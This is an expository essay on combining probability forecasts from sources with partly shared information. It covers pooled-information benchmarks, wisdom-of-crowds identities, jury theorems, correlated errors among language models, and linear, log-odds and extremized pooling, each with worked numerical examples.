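# Combining predictions from sources that see different information

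## What is lost when predictors share only their predictions?

Forecast aggregation means combining several predictions of the same event into one. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) starts with an example in which three weather services put the chance of rain in Tel Aviv on a Friday at 60%, 77% and 90%. All three may have sound models and good data. If they disagree because each has data the others lack, the best forecast uses all of that data, and it may not be any of the three numbers or their average.

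In the standard example, a physician and an AI model each estimate the probability that a patient has a collapsed lung. The model uses only the chest X-ray, while the physician has also examined the patient. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, suggest a way to tell whether the examination matters. If two patients have identical X-rays and the physician correctly picks out the one who is ill, the physician must have information that the X-ray does not contain. Because identical X-rays are very rare, the researchers group patients whom no model in a chosen class can tell apart, and check whether the physician's judgment still predicts the diagnosis within each group. It did in groups covering nearly 30% of patients, even though the physicians were no more accurate than the models on average. Comparing overall accuracy would not have revealed this.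 *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) stresses that whether an expert adds anything to an algorithm is a separate question from whether the expert beats it.

The obvious remedy is to pool all the features and make a single prediction from them, but *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lists several obstacles. Much of what a doctor notices, such as a patient's mood or smell, is hard to encode for a model, and the doctor cannot use the mass of data on which the model was trained. Law or contract may forbid sharing, or the data may be too large to send. One team may have the tools to learn from CT scans and another the tools to learn from physicians' notes, with nobody able to handle both. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) adds that even two willing economists would need years to tell each other everything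 they had ever learned. A probability, by contrast, is easy to send and means the same thing to everyone.

### The basic terms

A predictor's *signal* is everything it observes about a case. Two predictors have signals s₁ and s₂, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *information structure* is the joint probability distribution P(s₁, s₂, y), which gives the probability of each combination of signals and outcome and therefore determines how much the two signals overlap. Most of the theory assumes a *common prior*, meaning that the predictors start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. Each predictor then reports xᵢ = P(y = 1 | sᵢ).

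The *pooled-information forecast* is x* = P(y = 1 | s₁, s₂), the best forecast for someone who saw both signals and knew the information structure. Arieli and colleagues attribute it to an imaginary "omniscient expert", and recent work such as *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark for an aggregator who has only the reports. The standard is demanding, but x* still lies strictly between 0 and 1 when the two signals together don't settle the diagnosis.

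*Squared error*, also called the Brier score, is E[(x − y)²], the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 1/2 gets 1/4. Arieli and colleagues prove that the squared error of any combined forecast f exceeds that of the pooled-information forecast x* by E[(f − x*)²]. The randomness that remains in the outcome once both signals are fixed adds the same amount to both errors, so the difference between them depends only on how far f is from x*.

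Predictions are *calibrated* if events given a probability of p happen with frequency p, so that an event happens in 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8. In notation adapted slightly from Tang and Zhang (2026), *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, this means E[y | x = p] = p. Calibration is a weak requirement. A doctor who quotes the base rate of a disease to every patient is perfectly calibrated, even though the predictions don't distinguish between patients.

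### Two reports of 0.8

Suppose that both predictors report 0.8 and that both are calibrated. What should someone who has only these two numbers believe?

Suppose the prior is 1/2 and two predictors each see a different signal that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both signals point to the event, each predictor reports 0.8. Both signals point to it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the event is going to happen, and with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is not. The pooled-information forecast is therefore 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 16/17, or about 0.94. This is higher than the simple average of the reports, which is still 0.8, because it takes into account that two separate pieces of evidence point the same way.

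Now suppose that both predictors saw the same signal, as when two doctors read the same lab result. The second report adds no information, so the pooled-information forecast is 0.8. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, draws the same contrast with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people who have each seen one flip land heads will both put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The pooled answer is 3/4 if they saw different flips and 2/3 if they saw the same one.

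So far the pooled-information forecast has been at or above the individual reports, but it can also be lower. Suppose two predictors each see a different signal, which is either high or low. Both signals are high in 8% of cases, only the first in 32%, only the second in 32%, and neither in 28%. The event happens exactly when the signals differ. For example, the signals could be two blood markers, where only one rises in the disease and both rise only when the sample has spoiled. Each predictor's signal is high in 40% of cases, and in 32% of cases it is high and the event happens, so a predictor who sees a high signal correctly reports 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8. When both report 0.8, both signals are high, so the event is impossible and the pooled-information forecast is 0.

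This result does not depend on the prior being 0.64. If the four probabilities above are changed to 1/16, 4/16, 4/16 and 7/16, the prior becomes 1/2, but a high signal still warrants a prediction of 0.8 and two high signals still rule the event out.

The correct combined forecast for the same pair of reports can thus be 0.94, 0.8 or 0, even though neither predictor has made a mistake. No formula that uses only the reports can be right in all three structures. Arieli and colleagues give a more extreme example, with two structures that produce the same possible forecasts, for instance 0.6 and 1/3. In the first, matching forecasts mean that the event is certain and differing forecasts rule it out; in the second, the reverse is true. Someone who knows which structure applies is always right, but if the possible forecasts are close enough to 1/2, someone who doesn't know can do hardly better than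 always answering 1/2.

That second person doesn't know how the signals fit together, and even a little of that knowledge can help a lot. Tang and Zhang note that pooling is ordinary Bayesian inference for anyone who knows the joint information structure, and they give an example in which much less knowledge is enough. In a medical version of their example, there are three equally common types of patient, A, B and C. One expert cannot tell A from B and reports 0.3 for both, and 0.7 for C. Another cannot tell B from C and reports 0.6 for both, and 0.1 for A. Since the first expert is calibrated, the true probabilities for A and B must average 0.3. A's is 0.1, so B's is 0.5. Anyone who knows which types each report covers can recover 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, a finer set of forecasts than either expert has, without seeing any diagnoses.

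People often misjudge how much their information overlaps with another predictor's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's clinical history and sometimes with an AI model's predictions. The history improved their diagnoses, but the model's predictions did not on average, even though the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In the account of belief updating that best fit the data, the radiologists gave the model too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. If both put the probability of disease at 0.8, for example, and the prior odds were even, treating them as independent would give 0.94 when the right answer is nearer 0.8.

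### Substitutes and complements

In a worse case, even knowing the information structure does not help. Suppose two predictors each observe one random bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the outcome is whether the bits differ (the XOR, or "exclusive or", function). Neither bit alone helps predict the outcome, so both predictors always report 1/2. Unlike the reports in the example with the high and low signals, these cannot be used to recover what the predictors saw. Yet the two bits together determine the outcome, so the pooled-information forecast is always 0 or 1. Arieli and colleagues use this example to show that, without some restriction on the information structure, no rule for combining reports can guarantee an excess error below 1/4, which is what always answering 1/2 achieves.

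The XOR bits are an extreme instance of *informational complements*, signals that are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone. *Informational substitutes* are signals that are worth less once the other is known. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, illustrate both with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since either makes the other less useful. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements: each is only loosely related to rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together. (The exact definitions vary, mainly in whether they also cover learning part of a signal.)

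The worth of a signal here is the error it removes when someone uses it as well as possible. For the four structures above, the squared error of an ideal forecaster comes to:

| Structure | No signal | One signal | Both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signals, each right 80% of the time | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
| The same signal twice | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| High and low signals, event when they differ (prior 0.64) | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0 |
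| XOR | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

In the first row, the first signal removes 0.090 and the second removes 0.042, less than half as much, so the signals are substitutes even though their errors are independent. In the last two rows, nearly all the value comes from adding the second signal.

In research on people working with AI, "complementary information" often means only that one party adds something to the other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) states a stricter test, that the value of both signals together exceeds the sum of their separate values. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using two blood tests as the truth, and found that each side added to the other. This is good evidence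 that neither made the other redundant, but it does not show that they are complements in the strict sense, because the signals in the first row of the table also add to each other.

Whether signals are substitutes or complements also depends on the decision, not only on the signals. Amin and colleagues consider a very rare disease that doctors treat only above some threshold of confidence. A physician's bedside observations and an AI model's reading of the records may be independent evidence, but neither may be enough alone to reach the threshold. Each is then worth nothing to the treatment decision without the other. Chen and Waggoner asked whether any non-trivial signals are substitutes for every decision, and their answer was largely no. They also describe signals with two parts, one that duplicates the other party's information and one that is useless without it. A doctor and a model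 that have studied the same scan may well have signals of this kind.

### How the methods differ

Methods for pooling forecasts differ in what the parties communicate. Averaging uses one probability from each party. In an agreement protocol, the parties take turns stating and revising their forecasts, and each revision can reveal a little more of the signal behind it. Traders in a prediction market do something similar through prices. More rounds don't help when the outcome is the XOR of two independent fair bits and each party sees only one of them. Frongillo and colleagues point out that both parties forecast 1/2 from the outset, so neither has a reason to revise, although a single message giving one party's bit would let the other work out the outcome.

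Some methods also need past cases with known outcomes. Stacking, which trains a second model on such cases to combine the predictors' outputs, can make up for not knowing the information structure. With enough cases, the second model would learn that the event never happened when both predictors said 0.8. Arieli and colleagues object that many decisions have no such record, as when a patient asks several physicians for a prognosis only once.

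Without past outcomes, anyone combining predictions has to assume how much the predictors' information overlaps. Multiplying the evidence as if it were independent turns two reports of 0.8 into 0.94, while averaging them gives 0.8. The first method is right if the evidence really is independent, and the second if both predictors saw the same information. Both fail badly if the signals are complements.

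The remaining difference is honesty, which much of the theory assumes. Squared error partly supports this assumption because it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. But this works only if someone eventually observes the outcome and the forecaster cares only about the score. A forecaster with a stake in the decision can greatly distort the combined forecast with one false report. In the structure with independent signals, honest reports of 0.8 and 0.2 cancel out, giving a pooled-information forecast of 0.5. If the second predictor reports 0.8 instead, an aggregator who trusts both arrives at 0.94.

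## When is a crowd more accurate than its members?

Accounts of crowd accuracy usually start with a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where entrants paid sixpence to guess an ox's weight after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton analyzed the 787 usable entries. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he reported that the median (middle) guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the true weight of 1,198 pounds.

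Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that both numbers were slightly off. The median guess was 1,208 pounds and the true weight was 1,197. The mean guess, which Galton published only after a reader asked about it, was also 1,197, although the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. One entrant, the only winner, also guessed exactly 1,197. The mean was therefore more accurate than 786 of the guesses and tied with one, but nobody could have identified the winning guess before the weighing.

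### Average error minus disagreement

Some short algebra explains how mostly poor guesses can have a good average. Call the estimates x₁ to xₙ, their mean x̄ and the truth y. Each member's error has two parts, xᵢ − y = (x̄ − y) + (xᵢ − x̄). Squaring this and averaging over the members makes the cross term vanish, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. What remains is

(x̄ − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

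The crowd's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* and showed that it also holds for weighted averages. Social scientists call it the diversity prediction theorem.

Suppose three people estimate 4, 7 and 13, and the truth is 9. Their squared errors are 25, 4 and 16, which average 15. Their mean is 8, and the estimates' squared distances from it are 16, 1 and 25, which average 14. The crowd's squared error is the difference, 15 − 14 = 1. For Galton's ox, both averages are about 3,800 and the difference is zero.

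Since a variance cannot be negative, the mean never does worse than the members do on average, and it does better whenever any of them disagree. The identity does not guarantee that the mean beats the best member. If the truth in the example were 7, the average squared error would again be 15 and the crowd's would again be 1, but the person who said 7 would have made no error. The mean can also be less accurate than most members. If the truth is 9, four people say 9 and a fifth says 19, the mean is 11 and four of the five are closer. The median would be exactly right. Dietrich and List (2026) prefer the median to the mean in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, partly because stray answers affect it less.

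*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects to concluding from the identity that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate, because more disagreement usually comes with more individual error. If the person who said 4 had said 1 instead, with the truth still at 9, the variance would rise from 14 to 24, but the average squared error would rise from 15 to 28, and the crowd's squared error would rise from 1 to 4. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, also found that a wider spread went with a larger crowd error in real forecasts. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, therefore uses "diversity" to mean weak correlation between the members' errors over many questions.

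Disagreement is still useful because anyone can measure it before the true answer is known. The crowd's squared error cannot be negative, so the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the variance of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose new training examples, picking the inputs on which their networks disagreed most. Agreement does not show that the members are accurate, since they may all be making the same mistake.

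Being more accurate than its members is a much lower standard for a crowd than matching a forecast based on all their information. If two independent reports are both 0.8, for example, their average is also 0.8, which is well short of the pooled-information forecast. This gap is the reason for *extremizing*, which means moving a combined forecast further from the prior.

### What correlated errors cost

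The identity describes a single question after the fact. Predicting how much a larger crowd will help takes an assumption about errors. Suppose that the n estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions. Each has error variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the mean is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of size rs², divided by n², which simplifies to

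s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

With independent errors, r is 0 and the formula gives s²/n, so a crowd of ten has a tenth of one person's expected squared error. With s² = 1 and r = 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.55 for ten people and 0.505 for a hundred, and no crowd gets below 0.5, which is the expected squared error for just two people with independent errors.

A bias that every member shares adds its square to the crowd's error, however large the crowd is. Reia and Fontanari found that if estimates are assumed to be unbiased, the crowd's predicted advantage over its members is far larger than the one in their data.

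### Condorcet's jury theorem

A similar result about voting is much older than Galton's article. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a yes-or-no question that each voter answers correctly with the same probability p, greater than 1/2, independently of the others. His theorem states that the majority is more likely to be right as the number of voters grows (taking odd numbers to avoid ties), and that this probability approaches 1. With three voters and p = 0.6, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With 101 such voters, the probability is about 0.98.

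Without independence, a majority can be less reliable than its members. Suppose all three voters are right on 40% of questions and only one is right on the rest, with each voter equally often the one who is right. Each voter is then right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40% of the time. Dependence can also help the majority. If exactly two voters are right on 90% of questions, with each pair equally common, and none is right on the other 10%, each voter is again right 60% of the time, but the majority is right 90% of the time.

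The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never influence one another can still err together because they have the same evidence, concepts or methods. A secret ballot therefore does not guarantee independent votes. In Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), the shared evidence is sometimes misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. As the jury grows, the majority's reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

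Suppose the evidence points to the truth in 70% of trials and each juror independently reads it correctly 75% of the time. A single juror is right in 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of trials, as in Condorcet's example. Three jurors reach 64%, so close to Condorcet's 65% that a small jury's record would barely reveal the difference. But 101 jurors reach only 70%, where Condorcet's theorem would give 98%, because voting cancels the jurors' misreadings but not the errors in the evidence.

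In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List extend the theorem to medians of numerical estimates. They allow for situations that mislead most people, provided these are no more common than situations that are helpful to the same degree. Larger crowds are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability generally levels off below 1.

### Shared noise and shared information

The limit on the jury's accuracy applies to every method of combining votes, because the jurors have no information beyond what they share. In other crowds, each member also has some private information, and the limit comes from averaging. Correlation alone does not distinguish the two cases, as two imaginary crowds of ten show.

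Ten people estimate an ox's weight from the same blurred photograph. The blur adds shared noise, an error with variance 0.25 that is the same for everyone, and each person adds an independent error with variance 0.25. Each estimate has error variance 0.5, and the errors of any two estimates have correlation 0.5. The mean of the ten has an expected squared error of 0.275. With no other information about the weight, no other way of combining these estimates could do better.

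Another crowd reads the same published estimate, whose error has variance 1, and each member also makes a private measurement with an independent error of variance 1. Each sensibly reports the average of the two, which again has error variance 0.5 and correlation 0.5 with the other reports. The mean of ten reports again has an expected squared error of 0.275. But someone who saw the published estimate and all ten measurements could average eleven independent numbers, with an expected squared error of 1/11, or about 0.09. The published estimate should get one-eleventh of the weight, but averaging the reports gives it half, because each person has already given it half the weight in their own report.

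The reports of these two crouds can follow exactly the same distribution, but asking a second question can distinguish them. Suppose the published estimate is 10 and the private measurements average 16, so the reports average 13. Each member is then asked to predict the average of the others' reports. Members know that the others have also read the published estimate, and they expect the others' measurements to fall around the true value. Each member's best guess of that value is their own report, so they predict the midpoint between 10 and that report. These predictions average 11.5.

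Someone who knows how the members weigh their evidence can now work backwards. If 11.5 is halfway between the published estimate and 13, the published estimate must be 10, and the measurements must average 16. The pooled estimate is then (10 + 10 × 16)/11, or about 15.5, well above the crowd's 13. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) develops a method of this kind.

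### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) choose between fixed answers by asking everyone for their own answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. They then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

One of their examples is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know Philadelphia as a large historic city and answer yes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35% of people answer no when such a statement is false and 10% do when it is true, and that everyone knows these rates and initially considers both cases equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone inclined to answer no is 78% sure that the statement is false and predicts that 29% of people will say no. Someone inclined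 to answer yes thinks there is a 42% chance that it is false and predicts that 20% will say no. The average prediction is 24%, but 35% say no. Because "no" is more popular than predicted, it is the "surprisingly popular" answer, and the rule correctly selects it.

If the statement had been true, only 10% would have said no, compared with an average prediction of 21%, and the rule would have selected "yes". A majority vote gives "yes" in both cases. The rule works here because every prediction of the "no" share is a weighted average of its two possible values, 10% and 35%. The correct answer always gets the higher of its two possible shares, so the predictions fall short of it. The person running the poll doesn't need to know the information structure, because the respondents' predictions reveal enough about it.

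Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. Over 490 questions, it made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The rule requires asking each person one extra question, but it doesn't need a record of who had been right before.

The rule depends on people predicting one another's answers well. If the 35% who know about Harrisburg assume that it is common knowledge and predict 80% for "no", while the others predict 20%, the average prediction is 41%. This is higher than the actual 35%, so the rule selects the wrong answer. The rule can also fail on very easy questions. If 97% of people answer correctly but everyone expects 99% to do so, the wrong answer gets 3% of the vote instead of the expected 1%, and the rule selects it despite a nearly unanimous correct vote. If nobody's answer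 depends on the truth, predictions about other people's answers cannot supply the missing evidence.

### When members see one another's answers

So far each member has answered alone. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich estimated factual quantities five times. Between rounds, some saw no other answers, some saw the average of the others' answers, and some saw every answer. Those who saw other answers moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not improve. By the identity, if disagreement falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the members' average error must fall. Seeing other answers therefore made individuals more accurate on average, but it did not help anyone who was already using the crowd's average.

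Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more favorable result with 1,360 online participants. When everyone saw the answers of the same number of neighbors, the group average became more accurate. People whose first estimates were better tended to revise them less, so the others moved toward them. When one participant was visible to all the rest, the average moved toward that person's estimate, whether or not this brought it closer to the truth. The two experiments are compatible, because exchanging answers helps a crowd when the better-informed members revise less and no single member is visible to too many others, and these conditions don't always hold.

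Some procedures for expert panels try to keep independent judgment separate from discussion. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues describe one, called IDEA, in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. Experts first research the question and give an anonymous estimate with their reasons. They then see everyone's estimates and reasons, discuss them, and give a second anonymous estimate, which goes into the final average. By giving reasons, experts can share private evidence that a number alone would not convey, and the first round records what each expert thought before hearing from the others.

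### Crowds of language models

Language models can make correlated errors even when they don't see one another's answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Overall agreement would have been a poor measure, because two accurate models agree mostly by being right. On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and four-option questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

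Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. Even after accounting for this, more accurate models made more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Choosing strong models from different companies therefore does not guarantee that their errors will be independent.

The random baseline exaggerates how peculiar shared wrong answers are to language models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would probably also pick the same wrong one more than a third of the time. The cause matters little for majority voting, though, because the majority is wrong whenever most voters choose the same wrong option.

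A majority vote improves accuracy less when the voters tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and the average score was 0.746. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, higher than eleven of the models and lower than four. Fifteen independent voters, each with an accuracy of 0.746, would have reached about 0.98. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

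At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues infer that the models collectively contain the knowledge needed to answer them, but that no unsupervised way of combining the models' answers can recover it. The figure is weak evidence for this, because at least one of fifteen people guessing independently among four options would be right on 98.7% of questions. The experiment also tested only one way of combining the answers, an equal-weight majority vote, so it does not rule out better ones. The best model alone would have scored higher, but identifying it requires graded answers.

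A crowd of models can do better when its members are chosen to have different errors. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used five models to forecast 113 events and compared 101 ways of drawing five forecasts from them, with at most three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, yet leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two made similar forecasts and could largely replace each other. Since Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the team on the same events, its advantage would probably shrink on new ones.

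A crowd can also beat its average member and still be inaccurate. Douven asked 15 models about 94 prediction-market questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The plain average of their forecasts had a squared error of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 1/2, and market prices did far better than the models in the wider study. A weighted combination fitted to 160 earlier questions had an error of 0.241. It tended to rely most on models whose errors differed from the others', largely regardless of their individual accuracy. Nine of the fifteen models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

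## How should forecasts be pooled when their overlap is unknown?

Someone who has only one probability from each predictor, with no past outcomes and no chance of discussion, has to combine the probabilities with a formula. According to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, the most widely used formulas are the linear pool and the log-odds pool (also called the log-linear or logarithmic pool). A full Bayesian analysis would be better in principle, but it needs a model of how each reported probability depends on the truth, which is hard to obtain.

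The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the reported probabilities,

f = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

with weights that sum to 1. Without a record of who has been accurate, the weights are usually equal.

The *log-odds pool* works with odds. A probability x has odds x/(1 − x), so 0.8 has odds of 4, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. The pool adds up the weighted log-odds,

log(f/(1 − f)) = a₁ log(x₁/(1 − x₁)) + … + aₙ log(xₙ/(1 − xₙ)),

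and converts the total back into a probability. This amounts to raising each report's odds to the power of its weight and multiplying the results.

The linear pool turns two reports of 0.8 into 0.8, whatever the weights. The log-odds pool also gives 0.8 if the weights are 1/2 each. With weights of 1 each, it multiplies the odds (4 × 4 = 16) and gives 16/17, or 0.94.

When the log-odds weights sum to 1, a simple average and a log-odds pool give different results only if the reports differ. Reports of 0.5 and 0.99 have a simple average of about 0.75, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.91. Reports of 0.5 and 0 average to 0.25, while the log-odds pool gives 0. If the predictors are calibrated, 0 is correct, because an event never happens when a calibrated predictor gives it a probability of 0. But an overconfident 0 does much more damage to a log-odds pool than to a simple average.

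Adding log-odds is right only when the prior is 1/2. Each report already includes the prior, so adding the log-odds of two reports counts it twice. If the signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning independent once the outcome is fixed, the pooled-information forecast has odds equal to the product of the two reports' odds divided by the prior odds. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which it rains on 30% of days and two weather services both report 50%. The right answer is 70%, because each service has separate evidence that raised its forecast from 30%. Two conditionally independent reports of 0.8 give a pooled forecast of 0.94 if the prior is 0.5, 0.8 if the prior is 0.8, and 0.64 if the prior is 0.9.

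### What the axioms imply

One way to choose a pool is to list the properties a sensible rule should have and see which rules have them. *Unanimity* means that if everyone reports the same probability, the pool returns it. *Event-by-event independence* means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the predictors gave it. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) cites a proof that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools have both properties.

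*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes a form of consistency in which an event gets the same probability whether one adds up its parts before or after pooling. The log-odds pool, extended to several outcomes, lacks this property. Suppose two doctors both put the chance of pneumonia at 0.5. The first divides this into 0.4 for bacterial and 0.1 for viral pneumonia, and the second does the reverse. With equal weights, the extended pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, which gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 (for no pneumonia), and rescales these to sum to 1. The pooled chance of pneumonia is then 0.44. If the doctors had not distinguished the two types, it would have been 0.5, which is what the linear pool gives in both cases.

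The main argument for the log-odds pool is *external Bayesianity*. When everyone learns the same new fact and agrees on its significance, the pooled forecast should be the same whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose one doctor puts the chance of a disease at 0.8 and another at 0.2. A test then comes back positive, and both doctors agree that a positive result is four times as likely in patients with the disease. Each doctor's odds are multiplied by 4, so their forecasts become 0.94 and 0.5, which average 0.72. If they had averaged first, the test would have raised their pooled forecast from 0.5 to 0.8. The result of averaging, or linear pooling, therefore depends on the order. The log-odds pool with weights of 1/2 gives 0.8 in either order. As *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains, the property holds if the weights sum to 1. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*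 (2022) lists a converse result, that only log-linear pools satisfy unanimity, external Bayesianity and a technical condition on how the reports enter the formula.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no pooling formula is both externally Bayesian and consistent when events are merged, unless it copies one chosen predictor. The same paper mentions that the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek doubted that this matters, because a pooled forecast is not any one person's belief and so need not behave like one.

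A more practical objection is that the axioms have little to do with accuracy. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) observe in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* that the rules the axioms favor are rarely right for any natural information structure. For example, unanimity forces a pooled forecast of 0.8 when two reports are both 0.8, which is wrong if the reports rest on separate evidence.

External Bayesianity has a similar problem. Giving each source a log-odds weight of 1 is right for independent evidence with even prior odds, but it violates the axiom because it counts the shared test result twice. In the example, the doctors' odds after the test are 16 and 1, which multiply to 16 instead of the correct 4. Dividing by the prior odds, which the test raises from 1 to 4, fixes this (16 × 1 / 4 = 4). A formula that uses only the reports cannot make this correction, because the same reports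 could come from shared or separate evidence.

### Why an average is too timid

Even if every forecast is calibrated, their average usually is not. In the earlier example with two independent signals that are each right 80% of the time, two reports of 0.8 average to 0.8, but the event then happens 94% of the time. Extremizing corrects this by multiplying the distance of the average x̄ from the prior μ by a factor d:

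f = μ + d(x̄ − μ).

A factor of 1 leaves the average alone, and a larger one moves it further out.

Some algebra gives the best factor. For a calibrated forecast, the covariance with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance. The covariance of x̄ with the outcome is therefore the average variance of the individual forecasts. The factor that minimizes squared error is this covariance divided by the variance of x̄, so

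d = (average variance of the forecasts) / (variance of their average).

By the same identity that relates a crowd's error to its members' disagreement, the numerator exceeds the denominator whenever the forecasts sometimes differ. The best factor is then above 1. If the n forecasts have equal variances and any two have correlation r, it simplifies to

d = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In the example with the 80% signals, the two forecasts have a correlation r of 0.36, so d is 2/1.36, or about 1.47. This moves the forecast from 0.8 to 0.94, which is exactly right. If both predictors had seen the same signal, r and d would both be 1.

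The best factor can still give a bad forecast in a particular case. In the earlier example, where the event happens only if exactly one of two signals is high, the forecasts have a correlation of −1/3, so the formula gives a best factor of 3. This factor lowers the average squared error. But the event is impossible when both reports are 0.8, yet the factor turns them into 1.12, which is not a valid probability.

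Many applications move the average toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, instead of away from the prior. The two methods are equivalent when the prior is 1/2, but otherwise they can move the average in opposite directions. If it rains on 30% of days and two services with separate evidence both forecast a 40% chance of rain, moving the average toward 0 gives a forecast below 40%, but the correct pooled forecast is 51%.

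### A model of partly shared evidence

The best factor depends on how much the forecasts overlap, which cannot be measured directly from a single round of reports. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016) use a *partial-information model*, in which forecasts differ because people use different parts of the evidence. They reject the common assumption that each forecaster sees the true probability plus random error. That assumption justifies averaging, but it describes people who apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes.

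The model treats all the evidence about an event as many small pieces, some favorable and some unfavorable, whose total follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The event happens if the total is positive, so its prior probability is 1/2. Each forecaster sees the sum X of a share δ of the evidence, knows that the rest has variance 1 − δ, and reports Φ(X/√(1 − δ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their evidence in common.

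To combine n reports, one first converts each into a *probit score* Φ⁻¹(pᵢ), which is 0 for a report of 0.5 and 0.84 for a report of 0.8, and averages the scores. If the average is m, the combined forecast is

p = Φ( γ √((1 − δ)/(1 − γδ)) · m ), where γ = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ).

The factor γ has the same form as the best extremizing factor above. It runs from 1, when everyone uses the same evidence, to n, when nobody's evidence overlaps. The square root is there because the group has seen more evidence than any one member, so less unseen evidence remains that could reverse the group's conclusion.

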